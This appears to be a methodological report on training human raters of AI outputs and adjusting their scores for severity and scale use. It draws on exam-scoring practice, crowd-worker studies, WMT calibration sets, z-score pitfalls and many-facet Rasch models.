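Organisations that score large exams use much the same procedure. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes the usual steps from the perspective of ETS, which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Raters study scored examples, practise, discuss the reasons for the correct scores, and take a test alone. Those who fail train again and get one more chance, and if they fail again, they can't score during that shift. Raters who pass must still qualify again at the start of every shift.

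Massachusetts gives state-test scorers two attempts at a qualifying set for each question, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. Scorers who fail are barred only from that question. Similarly, a rater of AI outputs could fail on one dimension and still score the rest. The scorers must also answer each question themselves before they train on it. Raters of AI outputs could do the same, because a rater who has already looked up how long cooked rice keeps is less likely to accept a confident wrong answer.

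Some programmes recheck raters during the day. NAEP's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* (2007) describes this practice in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of what pupils know. Teams generally scored a shared set of five to ten responses at the start of a shift and after any break of more than 15 minutes, so that supervisors could compare the raters' scores before ordinary work resumed. Many programmes also slip seeded items into live work.

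### What a pass predicts

Qualification tests are often so short that luck strongly affects who passes. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes a typical rule from US English tests, where raters scored short answers from 0 to 2. To qualify, a rater had to match the expert score on at least seven responses in one of two sets of ten. A rater failed a set if any score was two points off.

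Ignoring the rule about large misses, a rater who matches the experts 60% of the time in the long run has a 38% chance of passing a set of ten responses. A second attempt raises the chance to 62%. If the set had 40 responses and the same 70% pass mark, this rater would have only a 13% chance of passing on a single attempt, while a rater who matches the experts 80% of the time would have about a 96% chance. In *Rater Certification Tests*, Attali (2019) also expected such tests to have fairly low reliability and found support for this in data.

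Short tests are still somewhat informative. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, had 45 raters score 75 GRE essays as a test and then another 100 as they would in live scoring. Raters who did better on the test scored the later essays more accurately. A ten-essay test classified raters the same way as the full test 87% of the time. Short tests classified raters much less well when any large error meant failing, presumably because a single unlucky score could decide the result.

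The link was weaker in live scoring. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* followed 1,329 raters who had qualified for the English tests. Their scores differed from the experts' by about 0.16 points on average. Raters with ten percentage points more exact agreement in the qualification test were less than 0.01 points closer to the experts. Those who had missed a score by two points while qualifying were later 0.02 points further off. Scoring experience, higher degrees and a current teaching job made no difference.

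These figures probably understate the value of qualification tests, since the raters who failed never entered the data. Among the raters who remained, differences between raters explained about 3% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between responses explained 22%. The choice of responses can therefore make a short test much easier or harder, so comparing raters who took different sets may be unfair.

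### How long training lasts

The GRE studies suggest that daily rechecks may be unnecessary for experienced raters who work regularly. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019), 46 such raters scored up to 630 essays each, and the effect of calibrating on the first day lasted for at least three scoring days.

Time away from scoring appears to matter more. In *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found that accuracy in live GRE scoring fell as more days passed between sessions. A team that evaluates a new model every month or two should therefore retest its raters before each batch. Raters new to a rubric may also forget it faster than experienced GRE raters forget theirs.

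### Training crowd workers to judge AI text

AI evaluators have often used crowd workers with much less preparation. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether quick training could help. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, each judged whether five texts were written by humans or by GPT-3. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes. Untrained workers were right 49.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

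New groups of workers then received one of three kinds of training. Some read instructions to look for repetition and factual problems and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. The examples training had three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation. The comparison training showed each practice text beside one from the other source. Accuracy was 52% with instructions, 55% with examples and 53% with comparisons. Only the examples training significantly improved accuracy overall, and its effect was not significant within any single type of text.

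A few examples changed what workers paid attention to and raised their confidence, without making them much more accurate. In samples of their explanations, the share of comments about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form fell from 47% to 33%. "Definitely" answers rose from about 50% to 65%, a larger increase than in accuracy. These figures are weak evidence of how well a trained rater would score factuality today, because telling human from machine text is a different task from rating quality, and GPT-3 is now an old model.

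Karpinska and colleagues studied quality ratings directly. They had crowd workers score stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to a prompt and likability. GPT-2, an even older model, had written some of the stories, and people had written the others. When workers saw only one kind of story, they gave both similar scores. Another group saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side:

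| Dimension | GPT-2 alone | GPT-2 beside human story | Human story beside GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.83 |
| Coherence | 3.82 | 3.39 | 3.83 |
| Relevance | 3.44 | 2.70 | 3.49 |
| Likability | 3.42 | 2.99 | 3.48 |

The human story gave workers a standard for judging GPT-2's, and a gap appeared between the two stories' ratings on every dimension except grammar, where GPT-2 was already good. But agreement between workers stayed low. Krippendorff's alpha for the relevance of GPT-2's stories was 0.10 when workers rated them alone and 0.06 when they rated them beside human stories. A reference text can therefore correct a group's average rating while its members still disagree about individual outputs. Choosing a reference is also harder for current models, since a human answer may no longer be better than the model's.

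Three English teachers rated human stories higher than GPT-2's for relevance, with averages of 3.82 and 2.54, even though they didn't see the two kinds together. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, far more than the one or two that most crowd workers rated. They also had to readjust when they moved from the human stories to GPT-2's weaker ones, which suggests that practice sets should cover the full range of quality that raters will meet. Practice can't help raters who barely read the stories, though, and on average 42% of the crowd ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task.

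Screening can remove many such workers. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) trained 200 crowd workers to judge summaries on six dimensions, with good and bad examples of each. The workers then had to explain the instructions in their own words, pass an attention check and give yes/no answers on every dimension for three summaries. Only 26 did so with no more than one mistake. Those 26 then took an endurance test, which asked them to rate 40 summaries on how well each captured the important information, and 12 finished. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12.

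Eight of the 12 completed a further task, comparing the content of summaries. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53, against 0.08 for unscreened workers. But on 50 of the questions, the correlation between their scores and those of experts was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the workers were accurate. The first stage had checked their answers on only three yes/no judgments per dimension, so someone guessing on a single dimension would get all three right one time in eight. The second stage had tested whether they would finish the work, without checking their answers.

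Recent AI evaluations also train raters, but their results don't always isolate the effect of training. WMT introduced its 2026 tutorial along with other changes, and the two tax lawyers who practised together had also written their own guidelines.

### Accuracy or conformity

Discussion can correct raters' mistakes. Karpinska and colleagues asked two of the teachers to reconsider 60 scores on which they had disagreed strongly. The teachers first rescored the stories without seeing their earlier scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier judgment. Other disagreements arose because one teacher lacked general knowledge that the story relied on. After talking, the teachers reached a consensus in about 80% of cases. The remaining disagreements came from differences in strictness.

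But a consensus can form because one person is more confident or more senior. OpenAI's researchers agreed almost perfectly on comparisons they had discussed, which shows only that they had settled those cases. Greater agreement on new outputs would be better evidence of a shared standard, though not of a correct one, since higher agreement did not go with higher accuracy in the experiment by Clark and colleagues.

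Evaluators can test how accurately raters judge factuality by planting errors. For example, they could change the storage time in a correct answer about rice to two weeks, then see whether raters who have taken part in a discussion catch the error more often than raters who have only practised alone. The evaluators know the new claim is wrong without relying on the panel's opinion. Fluency has no such independent answer, so the best available check is probably to compare the raters with experts who took no part in the discussion. Safety is harder still to check, because some disagreements reflect valid differences in experience or values that training shouldn't remove.

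## Calibration sets and the adjustment of raw scores

Trained raters still differ in strictness, but an analyst who knows the size of a steady difference can subtract it. Raters' averages from ordinary work don't show that size. If one rater averages 4.1 and another 3.6, the first may be more lenient or may have scored better outputs. Knowles (2021) points out in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* that the first could even be the stricter of the two. A calibration set removes the ambiguity because every rater scores the same outputs.

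### Building the set

The size of the set determines how precisely it can measure severity. Suppose that, apart from being severe or lenient, a rater's scores scatter around the agreed scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard error of the severity estimate is then 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of outputs:

| Outputs in the set | Standard error of severity |
|---|---|
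| 5 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

Any error in the estimate of a rater's severity carries over to every score the analyst adjusts with it, so collecting more ordinary ratings doesn't reduce that error. If severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.4, adjusting for it with a five-output calibration set leaves an error of 0.36, which is hardly an improvement. With 100 outputs, the error is 0.08.

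Published calibration sets differ widely in size. Licht and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of sentences. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which evaluated speech translation in 24 languages, used 500 and suggests that 50 to 100 are still enough to spot a group of raters whose standards are off. Three raters for *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) scored five sessions on eight dimensions, discussed their disagreements, and then rated 209 sessions. Five sessions can expose an ambiguous rubric but are too few to measure a rater's severity precisely.

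Like a practice set, a calibration set needs to cover the whole range of quality. Licht and colleagues chose pairs ranging from very poor to very good on which several evaluators had agreed in earlier evaluations. This gives reliable reference scores, but it probably leaves out the borderline cases on which raters differ most. WMT drew its 2022 calibration sets at random. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) recommends choosing items more deliberately, to include human translations and the output of both strong and weak systems. If a set contained only excellent and terrible translations, most raters would score near the ends of the scale, and centrality would be hard to detect.

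A calibration set has to cover the range of scores on each dimension, since a set with plenty of factual errors may contain no clumsy prose. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), which compared human and AI ratings, selected five examples for each of six dimensions: two with high scores, one with a middle score and two with low scores. The same pattern would suit a calibration set, but with many more examples per dimension.

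Current models rarely write badly, so examples for the low end of the fluency scale may have to come from an older model or from deliberately damaged outputs. Damaged text is best kept away from ordinary rating work. Knowles and Lo compared the scores the same annotator gave a translated sentence in its original document and in a copy where other sentences had been damaged. Scores for sentences after the damage fell by an average of 1.9 points out of 100, while scores for those before it hardly changed.

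Finally, the calibration set needs reference scores. Experts can agree on them, as they do for a qualification test, or analysts can average all the raters' scores. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a large translation project at Meta, used the average over all the language directions it evaluated, which was 3.01. A panel average makes raters comparable with one another but can't correct leniency they all share. In either case, raters should score the set before they discuss it.

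### Subtracting a rater's severity

The simplest adjustment is a linear shift, which adds the same amount to all of a rater's scores on a dimension:

adjusted score = raw score + (agreed mean − rater's mean on the calibration set)

If the agreed mean is 3.0 and the rater's mean is 3.2, the rater is 0.2 points too lenient, and the analyst subtracts 0.2 from every score. A raw 4 becomes 3.8. Each dimension needs its own shift, as this invented example shows:

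| Dimension | Agreed mean | Rater's mean | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Relevance | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Fluency | 3.9 | 3.5 | +0.4 |
| Safety | 3.3 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| All four | 3.45 | 3.45 | 0 |

Someone who looked only at the overall mean would leave this rater's scores alone, although three of the four dimensions need adjusting.

A shift matters most when raters score different mixtures of systems. In the earlier example, an uneven split of the work put system B ahead of system A, which was better. A good calibration set would show that one rater was 0.4 too low and the other 0.4 too high. Correcting their scores by these amounts returns the averages to 3.6 for A and 3.4 for B.

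When the estimate of severity is rough, it can be better to apply only part of the shift. *No Language Left Behind* tried multiplying the shift by a constant, among other methods. With the five-output set above, applying a little over half the shift would leave an error of about 0.27 instead of 0.36. *SimLex-999* (2014), a collection of ratings of how similar word pairs are in meaning, used a more cautious rule. It adjusted the scores of only the 32 of 500 raters whose averages on a shared set were more than one point from the overall mean, and agreement rose slightly.

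### Using two fixed points

A shift can't correct centrality, because it moves high and low scores by the same amount. To stretch or compress a rater's scale, an analyst needs two groups of outputs with known averages, one of medium quality and one of high quality, for example. Suppose a rater gives these groups average scores of 3.4 and 4.6, when the agreed averages are 3.0 and 4.8. The adjustment has the form f(x) = βx + α, where

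β = (4.8 − 3.0) / (4.6 − 3.4) = 1.5

α = 3.0 − 1.5 × 3.4 = −2.1

So f(x) = 1.5x − 2.1. This changes a raw 4.0 only slightly, to 3.9, but moves a raw 5 to 5.4 and a raw 1 to −0.6, both off the scale.

Scores beyond the end of the scale do no harm if they are only averaged, but they are awkward to report and can't be right for an individual output on a scale whose top is 5. Clipping them to 5 lowers the average, so the adjusted mean no longer matches the agreed one.

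*No Language Left Behind* used a "moderated" shift that gets smaller near the ends of the scale. The researchers applied it to the average score for each translation direction:

adjusted = x − tanh(c) × tanh(d)

Here x is the raw average and c is the amount by which the raters' calibration mean exceeds the target, so c is negative for severe raters. The distance from x to the end of the scale in the direction of the adjustment is d. Tanh is close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 as the input grows. For raters who are 0.5 points too severe, a raw average of 3.0 becomes 3.45, and a raw average of 4.7 becomes 4.83, whereas a plain shift would have turned 4.7 into 5.2. The researchers compared this formula with plain, clipped and scaled shifts and found no dramatic difference. All of them brought the human scores closer to automatic measures of translation quality.

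### Z-scores

A z-score expresses a rating as a number of standard deviations above or below the rater's own mean:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose one rater has a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on a calibration set, and another has a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Converted to z-scores, a raw 4 is +1.2 from the first rater and +1.0 from the second. This corrects for differences in both severity and spread. *ELQA* (2022), which had people rate answers to questions about English on two criteria, calculated z-scores separately for each rater on each criterion. Factuality and fluency ratings can be standardized the same way.

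Z-scores have no absolute meaning, so a system with an average of 0 is average for its set, whether the set is excellent or dreadful. To return to the original scale, an analyst can multiply the z-scores by the standard deviation of the agreed scores and add the mean of the agreed scores. Z-scores also can't be calculated for a rater who gives every output the same score, because that rater's standard deviation is zero. According to Knowles, WMT removed such raters before calculating its rankings.

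Graham and colleagues urge caution about the higher agreement they got from standardising slider scores, because agreement also rose among workers they hadn't screened. When they sorted the scores into two categories, standardising raised kappa for the unscreened workers from 0.33 to 0.51, slightly above the 0.48 for standardised scores from screened workers. Higher agreement after standardising is therefore weak evidence that the scores have become more accurate.

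Riley and colleagues tested whether standardising made system rankings more repeatable by comparing z-scores with raw scores and two other methods. One multiplied each rater's scores so that all raters had the same mean. The other gave more weight to raters who marked more errors, on the theory that experts miss real errors more often than they invent false ones. Z-scores gave the most stable rankings, but the gain was often modest when each rater had scored all systems' translations of a document and everyone had done an equal share of the work. The gain was larger when the assignment was uneven or random. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend z-scores only weakly, since a good assignment provides much of the same benefit. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* combines the two methods.

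### The median and interquartile range

A single slip can distort a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose a rater scores ten calibration outputs on a slider from 0 to 100 and gives them 70, 72, 74 and so on up to 88. Now suppose the rater accidentally leaves the slider at 0 for the last one:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended scores | 79 | 5.7 | 79 | 10 |
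| With one accidental 0 | 70.2 | 23.9 | 77 | 10 |

Knowles and Lo suggest an alternative to z-scores that is less sensitive to outliers. It subtracts the median from each score and divides the result by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores.

Adjusting scores by each rater's median and interquartile range works best on a fine scale. On a five-point scale, the median usually moves in whole points, so it won't show that a rater is 0.2 points too lenient. If a rater gives more than three quarters of the outputs a 5, which is common with current systems, the interquartile range is zero and the formula divides by zero.

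### Calibrating translators across languages

Licht and colleagues wanted to know whether a translation system was good enough to use in a given language. They couldn't tell from raw scores, because the people who rate Hindi translations are usually not the people who rate Portuguese ones. A low average for Portuguese could mean poor translations or strict raters.

They first designed a scale called XSTS, which asks raters how closely two sentences match in meaning. Its anchors, in shortened form, are:

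| Score | Relation between the two sentences |
|---|---|
| 5 | Same meaning and same style |
| 4 | Same meaning, with differences only in expression, such as formality or emphasis |
| 3 | Mostly the same meaning, but unimportant details differ |
| 2 | Some shared details, but important information differs or is missing |
| 1 | Different topics, or less than half of the core ideas in common |

"James voted for Biden" and "Biden voted for James" would get a 2, even though they use the same words. Clumsy grammar doesn't lower the score, because the researchers considered fluency more subjective and often worked with languages where just preserving the meaning was hard.

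Licht and colleagues compared XSTS with direct assessment, a five-point rating of translation quality, on social media messages in six languages. Mean kappa was 0.55 for XSTS and 0.43 for direct assessment. XSTS had the higher kappa in only seven of the 12 translation directions, and nearly half of the average gain came from English to Indonesian, where kappa was 0.99 for XSTS and 0.35 for direct assessment. This version of XSTS also merged points 4 and 5 into one, and having only four points may have made agreement easier. Licht and colleagues report that a later study with five points confirmed the findings.

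The calibration study covered translation into and out of English for 14 languages. All the raters knew English, so they could all score the same 1,000 English pairs, each consisting of a machine translation and a human translation of the same sentence. The researchers took the median score for each pair, averaged the medians for each language, and shifted that language's results by the difference between its average and the agreed mean. A weakness of the method is that raters compared two English sentences in the calibration set but sentences in two different languages in their ordinary work, and Licht and colleagues assume that people apply the same standard to both.

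The shifts changed the order of the languages considerably. These are some of the scores for translation into English:

| Language | Raw score | Calibrated score | Training data (millions of sentence pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | 4.64 | 8.6 |
| Slovenian | 4.88 | 4.47 | 30.3 |
| Bosnian | 4.75 | 4.73 | 14.3 |
| Portuguese | 4.61 | 4.65 | 57.2 |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 | 4.19 | 51.0 |

After calibration, Portuguese moved from fifth place to second, and Hindi fell from first to third. The new order is more plausible because the system had far more training data for Portuguese, which is also closer to English. But Bosnian came first with only a quarter as much data as Portuguese, so the new order doesn't fully match expectations either.

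Licht and colleagues had no known true ranking to check against, so they also compared the human scores with a version of BLEU, an automatic measure of how much a translation overlaps with a human reference. Across all translation directions, the correlation rose from 0.797 for raw scores to 0.854 after the linear shift. A two-point adjustment, which also fixed the score for human translations at 4.687 in every language, reached only 0.839. That adjustment would have removed any real difference between languages in the quality of human translations.

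*No Language Left Behind* found a similar improvement on a larger scale, with up to 292 evaluators and 86 translation directions. Calibration raised the rank correlation between human scores and the paper's version of BLEU from 0.625 to 0.710. BLEU is a crude measure, but it doesn't depend on how strict the human raters are, so the closer match suggests that calibration removed some of the differences in strictness. The increase doesn't show that any particular language's score is right. *Omnilingual MT* based its rating protocol on XSTS partly because XSTS came with a calibration method.

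All these shifts apply to a group of raters. In *SeamlessM4T*, up to 30 people rated each language pair. Each item went to three of them, chosen more or less at random, and to two more if the first three disagreed by two points or more. Adjusting the group's average makes sense with this kind of assignment. If particular raters had scored particular systems, each rater would have needed a separate shift.

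### What rescaling cannot repair

Knowles and Lo examined the calibration sets that WMT collected in 2022 for six language pairs. For each pair, 8 to 17 annotators had scored the same 93 to 100 segments, mostly single sentences, on a slider from 0 to 100. Because everyone had scored the same translations in the same order, differences in the scores came from the annotators.

Some annotators differed in the range of scores they used. One English–Japanese annotator never scored a segment below 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. A z-score can correct for that. But another annotator treated the slider as if it had only a few positions, scoring 53 segments between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34. These clusters were close to the slider's labelled marks. The instructions didn't say whether to use the marks or the spaces between them, so both approaches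 were reasonable.

The most extreme annotator used only five adjacent scores:

| Score | 83 | 84 | 85 | 86 | 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of segments | 2 | 18 | 51 | 27 | 2 |

The standard deviation of these scores is about 0.78, so a difference of one point on the slider becomes 1.3 standard deviations. For an annotator with a standard deviation of 20, the same difference would take 26 points. Graham and colleagues note that ten points on their slider took up about 60 pixels, so one point would be about six pixels. Converting to z-scores could therefore turn a tiny mouse movement into a large difference in measured quality.

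Z-scores also leave the shape of a distribution unchanged. Suppose one rater gives half the outputs a 0 and the other half 100, while another spreads scores evenly between 0 and 100. After standardising, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But the first rater's scores are all −1 or +1, so they don't distinguish a good output from an excellent one.

Mapping ranks to a chosen distribution can change the shape of the score distribution. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) maps an AI judge's scores to the distribution of a user's past scores. If the user gave equal numbers of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s, four new answers ranked from worst to best by the judge receive 2, 3, 4 and 5. This preserves the order, but the lowest-ranked answer gets a 2 even if all four are excellent. The mapping also provides no basis for separating answers that the judge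 scored equally.

None of these methods can make raters agree on which outputs are better, because shifting or stretching a rater's scores leaves their order unchanged. For English–Japanese, the median rank correlation between two annotators was 0.25, and pairs of annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.69. The median was 0.14 for English–Chinese and 0.48 for English–Czech, the highest of the six language pairs. Standardising on the calibration set would not change these correlations. Reducing disagreement about order requires clearer instructions, more training or more raters. Knowles and Lo also suggest using calibration sets to screen annotators, but warn that selecting those who agree could exclude legitimate differences, such as those between speakers of different dialects.

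Annotators who went on to score more translations mostly kept the same score range and general shape of distribution. This is encouraging for calibration, because without that consistency an adjustment from the calibration set would be of little use on other work.

### Why standardising by batch is risky

WMT has sometimes calculated z-scores separately for each batch of 100 to 200 segments. In some years, this was because the released data identified the batch and not the annotator. Suppose an annotator gives a 70 to two equally good translations in different batches. In the first batch, the annotator's mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 20. In the second, they are 80 and 10:

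First batch: (70 − 60) / 20 = +0.5

Second batch: (70 − 80) / 10 = −1.0

The annotator may have been consistent, and the second batch may have contained better translations. Standardising by batch then lowers a translation's score because the others in its batch are good. In the WMT data, the rank correlation between an annotator's raw scores and their batch z-scores was usually above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.76. Standardising all of an annotator's scores with a single mean and standard deviation would always give a correlation of 1.

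The problem grew when WMT began giving annotators whole documents instead of isolated sentences. A batch of 100 segments couldn't include every system when there were ten or more systems and documents often ran longer than ten segments. As a result, some systems appeared alongside strong competitors more often than others did. Knowles recalculated WMT's rankings from 2018 to 2020 as if nobody had rated the human translations. The grouping of systems by significant differences changed in only one of 21 rankings based on isolated sentences, but in 12 of 25 based on documents.

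In the English–German ranking for 2020, AFRL was slightly ahead of PROMT. Knowles then lowered the scores of the human translations and recalculated the z-scores, leaving the raw scores of AFRL and PROMT unchanged. Dividing by 1.5 made AFRL significantly better than PROMT, and dividing by 2 made PROMT significantly better than AFRL.

The same mistake can hide progress in a live product. If a team standardises each month's scores separately, every month's average is zero, even if the product has improved.

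Calculating the mean and standard deviation from all of a rater's work is safer, as long as raters see a similar mixture of outputs. A calibration set avoids the problem of different mixtures because every rater scores the same outputs. Knowles warns that this can still fail, because raters may adjust their standards to the quality of what they see. Someone who was lenient on a mixed calibration set could become stricter after a long run of excellent outputs.

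### When a calibration set is worth the cost

A calibration set takes the same time whether a rater goes on to do a lot of work or very little. At WMT in 2022, each set had 100 segments, including a few repeats. The table shows how large a share of a typical annotator's work this was:

| Language pair | Annotators | Median number of other segments | Calibration share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 8 | 3,600 | 3% |
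| English–Japanese | 17 | 800 | 11% |

Some English–Japanese annotators scored only 200 other segments, so calibration took up a third of their work. For English–Czech, ten people completed only the calibration set.

Alternatively, all raters can score some of the same items as part of their ordinary work. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) had all annotators for a language rate about 35% of the items and divided the rest among them. With three annotators and 560 items, this comes to 952 ratings, 70% more than if each item had a single rating. The extra ratings also make the results for the shared items more precise. But shared items have no agreed scores, and a rater who joins later can be compared with the others only by rating the same items.

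Calibration is most useful when a few raters score most of the outputs, since each one's severity then has a large effect on the results. If 100 people each score 20 randomly assigned outputs, and severity varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.4, this variation adds an error of only about 0.04 to the overall average. Having each person also score a calibration set of 100 outputs would multiply the work by six to remove that small error. Careful assignment is a better use of effort in that case, perhaps with a few shared outputs and a statistical model that estimates severity from the overlap.

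## Statistical models that separate rater severity from output quality

A calibration set measures severity apart from the ordinary work. A rater model estimates severity from the ordinary scores themselves, together with the quality of the outputs. The simplest one adds three parts:

score = output quality + rater effect + noise

The rater effect is negative for a severe rater and positive for a lenient one. The analyst sees only the scores and estimates the output qualities and rater effects that reproduce them most closely.

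### Why the raters have to overlap

Suppose four raters score two outputs each, with no noise:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 3 | 4 | | |
| Rater B | 4 | 5 | | |
| Rater C | | | 2 | 3 |
| Rater D | | | 3 | 4 |

Suppose Raters A and B both score outputs 1 and 2, while Raters C and D both score outputs 3 and 4. A is a point harsher than B, and C is a point harsher than D. If C and D give lower scores than A and B, they may be harsher, or their outputs may be worse. The analyst can't tell which, because adding a point to the quality of outputs 3 and 4 and subtracting a point from the rater effects of C and D leaves every predicted score the same. Even with two ratings per output, adding more outputs won't help as long as the two pairs never score the same output.

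Suppose Rater B also scores output 3 and gives it a 4, which is two points above C's score and one above D's. By B's standard, the four outputs are worth 4, 5, 4 and 5, so the two pairs of outputs are equally good, although A and B's scores averaged 4 and C and D's averaged 3. Real data contain noise, so one shared rating is a weak basis for this conclusion. If B had given output 3 a 3 by mistake, outputs 3 and 4 would both seem a point worse.

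Raters can also be connected through another rater who scores some of the same essays. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Eckes, analyses a German writing test with 18 raters. One of them rated two of the essays scored by each of the other 17. Without that person, the panel would have split into separate groups of seven, eight and two, and nobody could have compared severity between groups.

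Using only part of the data can break the connections within it. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* found that all 142,030 marks from a British clinical exam were connected, but the marks from one pair of consecutive sittings fell into 19 separate groups. Analysing each month's ratings alone could cause the same problem.

Raters' scores on the same outputs don't always help compare their severity. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, from the documentation for the widely used analysis program Facets, requires connections through scores that aren't all at the extremes. If every rater gives an output the top score, the output could be slightly or far better than that score requires, so the scores don't show who is stricter. A shared set of flawless answers may therefore fail to connect the raters.

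Even fully connected scores have no natural zero. Raising every rater effect by a point and lowering every quality by a point leaves every predicted score unchanged, so analysts usually set the average rater effect to zero.

### Three ways to link raters

The most informative design is full crossing, in which every rater scores every output. Designs that need fewer ratings give some outputs a second rater or have every rater score a small shared set. The table compares these designs for four raters and 120 outputs. "Rotating pairs" means that each rater is paired equally often with each of the others.

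| Design | Total ratings | Outputs each pair of raters shares |
|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | 480 | 120 |
| Two raters for every output, in rotating pairs | 240 | 20 |
| A second rater for 24 outputs, in rotating pairs | 144 | 4 |
| All four raters for 8 outputs, one rater for the rest | 144 | 8 |

The last two designs require the same amount of rating, but the shared set gives each pair of raters twice as much overlap. This fits the results in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023). When only some examinees had more than one rater, standard errors were smallest if all raters scored the same linking set. Giving every examinee two raters reduced the errors further. With two raters per examinee, results were slightly better when each rater shared many examinees with two colleagues than when each shared one examinee with each of many colleagues.

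*A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation* also found full crossing the most accurate. Nested designs, which keep groups of raters apart, gave biased results for examinees scored by the most extreme raters. Spiral designs, in which different raters score different tasks by the same person, performed surprisingly well. A chatbot evaluator could similarly send a system's answers to different raters.

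### How much overlap is enough

One guideline puts the minimum overlap at about 7% of the data. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, note that very little evidence supports it. They studied a practical exam in which eight groups of examiners assessed different medical students. About three quarters of the examiners also scored four videos of students. These video scores supplied the overlap and made up 17.7% of the data. The researchers deleted some of them and recalculated the adjustment to each student's mark.

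The new adjustments had a median correlation with the originals of 0.93 with three videos per examiner, 0.85 with two, and 0.52 with one. These correlations overstate how well the smaller sets perform, because each is part of the full set. Adjustments from two pairs of videos with none in common had a median correlation of 0.58. With so few shared performances, a student's adjusted mark depends heavily on which ones the organisers chose.

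Two exams must share more raters and tasks to be linked accurately when fewer raters score each performance. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, simulated two exams with different examinees to find how many raters and tasks they had to share. Linking counted as successful if the errors were about as small as for two exams that didn't need linking. With 100 examinees, ten tasks and all ten raters scoring every performance, two shared tasks and one shared rater were enough. When only two of the ten raters scored each performance, the exams had to share about six raters and tasks in total. With 1,000 examinees, five tasks and two of 20 raters scoring each performance, the total rose to at least 12. The usual advice is to share five raters and five tasks, which would be more than necessary in the first case and too few in the last.

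Linking that succeeds by this criterion can still produce imprecise results, with a typical error of about 0.14 logits in the first case and 0.30 in the second.

Adjustment can also make scores less accurate. In *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, Yeates and McCray (2024) simulated the medical exam, so they knew every student's true mark. The table shows results for 12 exam stations, four videos per examiner and 80% of examiners taking part.

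| Difference in average severity between two schools, as a share of the scale | Error after adjustment, relative to raw marks | Students whose marks became more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 102% | 49% |
| 5% | 83% | 59% |
| 10% | 56% | 75% |
| 20% | 29% | 92% |

If the groups of examiners were equally strict on average, there was little to correct, so adjusting the marks mainly added error from the severity estimates. With two videos and half the examiners taking part, adjustment increased the error in the marks by 22%.

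The simulation favoured adjustment in one respect, because the stricter school always had the better students and so the raw marks hid the difference completely. Adjusted marks were also less accurate with 18 stations than with 12, which is puzzling because more stations should have helped. Yeates and McCray recommend keeping the raw marks unless the groups differ by at least 10% of the scale. A model can also limit the harm from adjustment by treating severities as draws from a common distribution, which moves the estimates for poorly measured raters towards the average. This has much the same effect as applying only part of a linear shift.

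### The many-facet Rasch model

The additive model, like a linear shift, can push scores past the ends of the rating scale. The many-facet Rasch model, which the statistician Mike Linacre set out in 1989, avoids this by adding and subtracting on a different scale.

Take two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k. The odds of the higher one are P_k / P_(k−1), where P stands for probability. Odds can't fall below zero, but their logarithm can take any value, so an analyst can add and subtract terms without running off the scale. Better quality should raise the log-odds of the higher score. A demanding dimension, a severe rater or a difficult step between the two scores should lower them. Giving each influence its own term produces the model:

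log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

- θ (theta) is the quality of the output.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the dimension. If outputs generally score lower on factuality than on fluency, factuality has the higher δ.
- ρ (rho) is the rater's severity, so a positive value means a severe rater.
- τ_k (tau) is the threshold between k − 1 and k. When δ and ρ are zero, an output with θ equal to τ_k is equally likely to get either score.

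All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. To fix the zero point, analysts usually set the average δ, the average ρ and the sum of the thresholds to zero.

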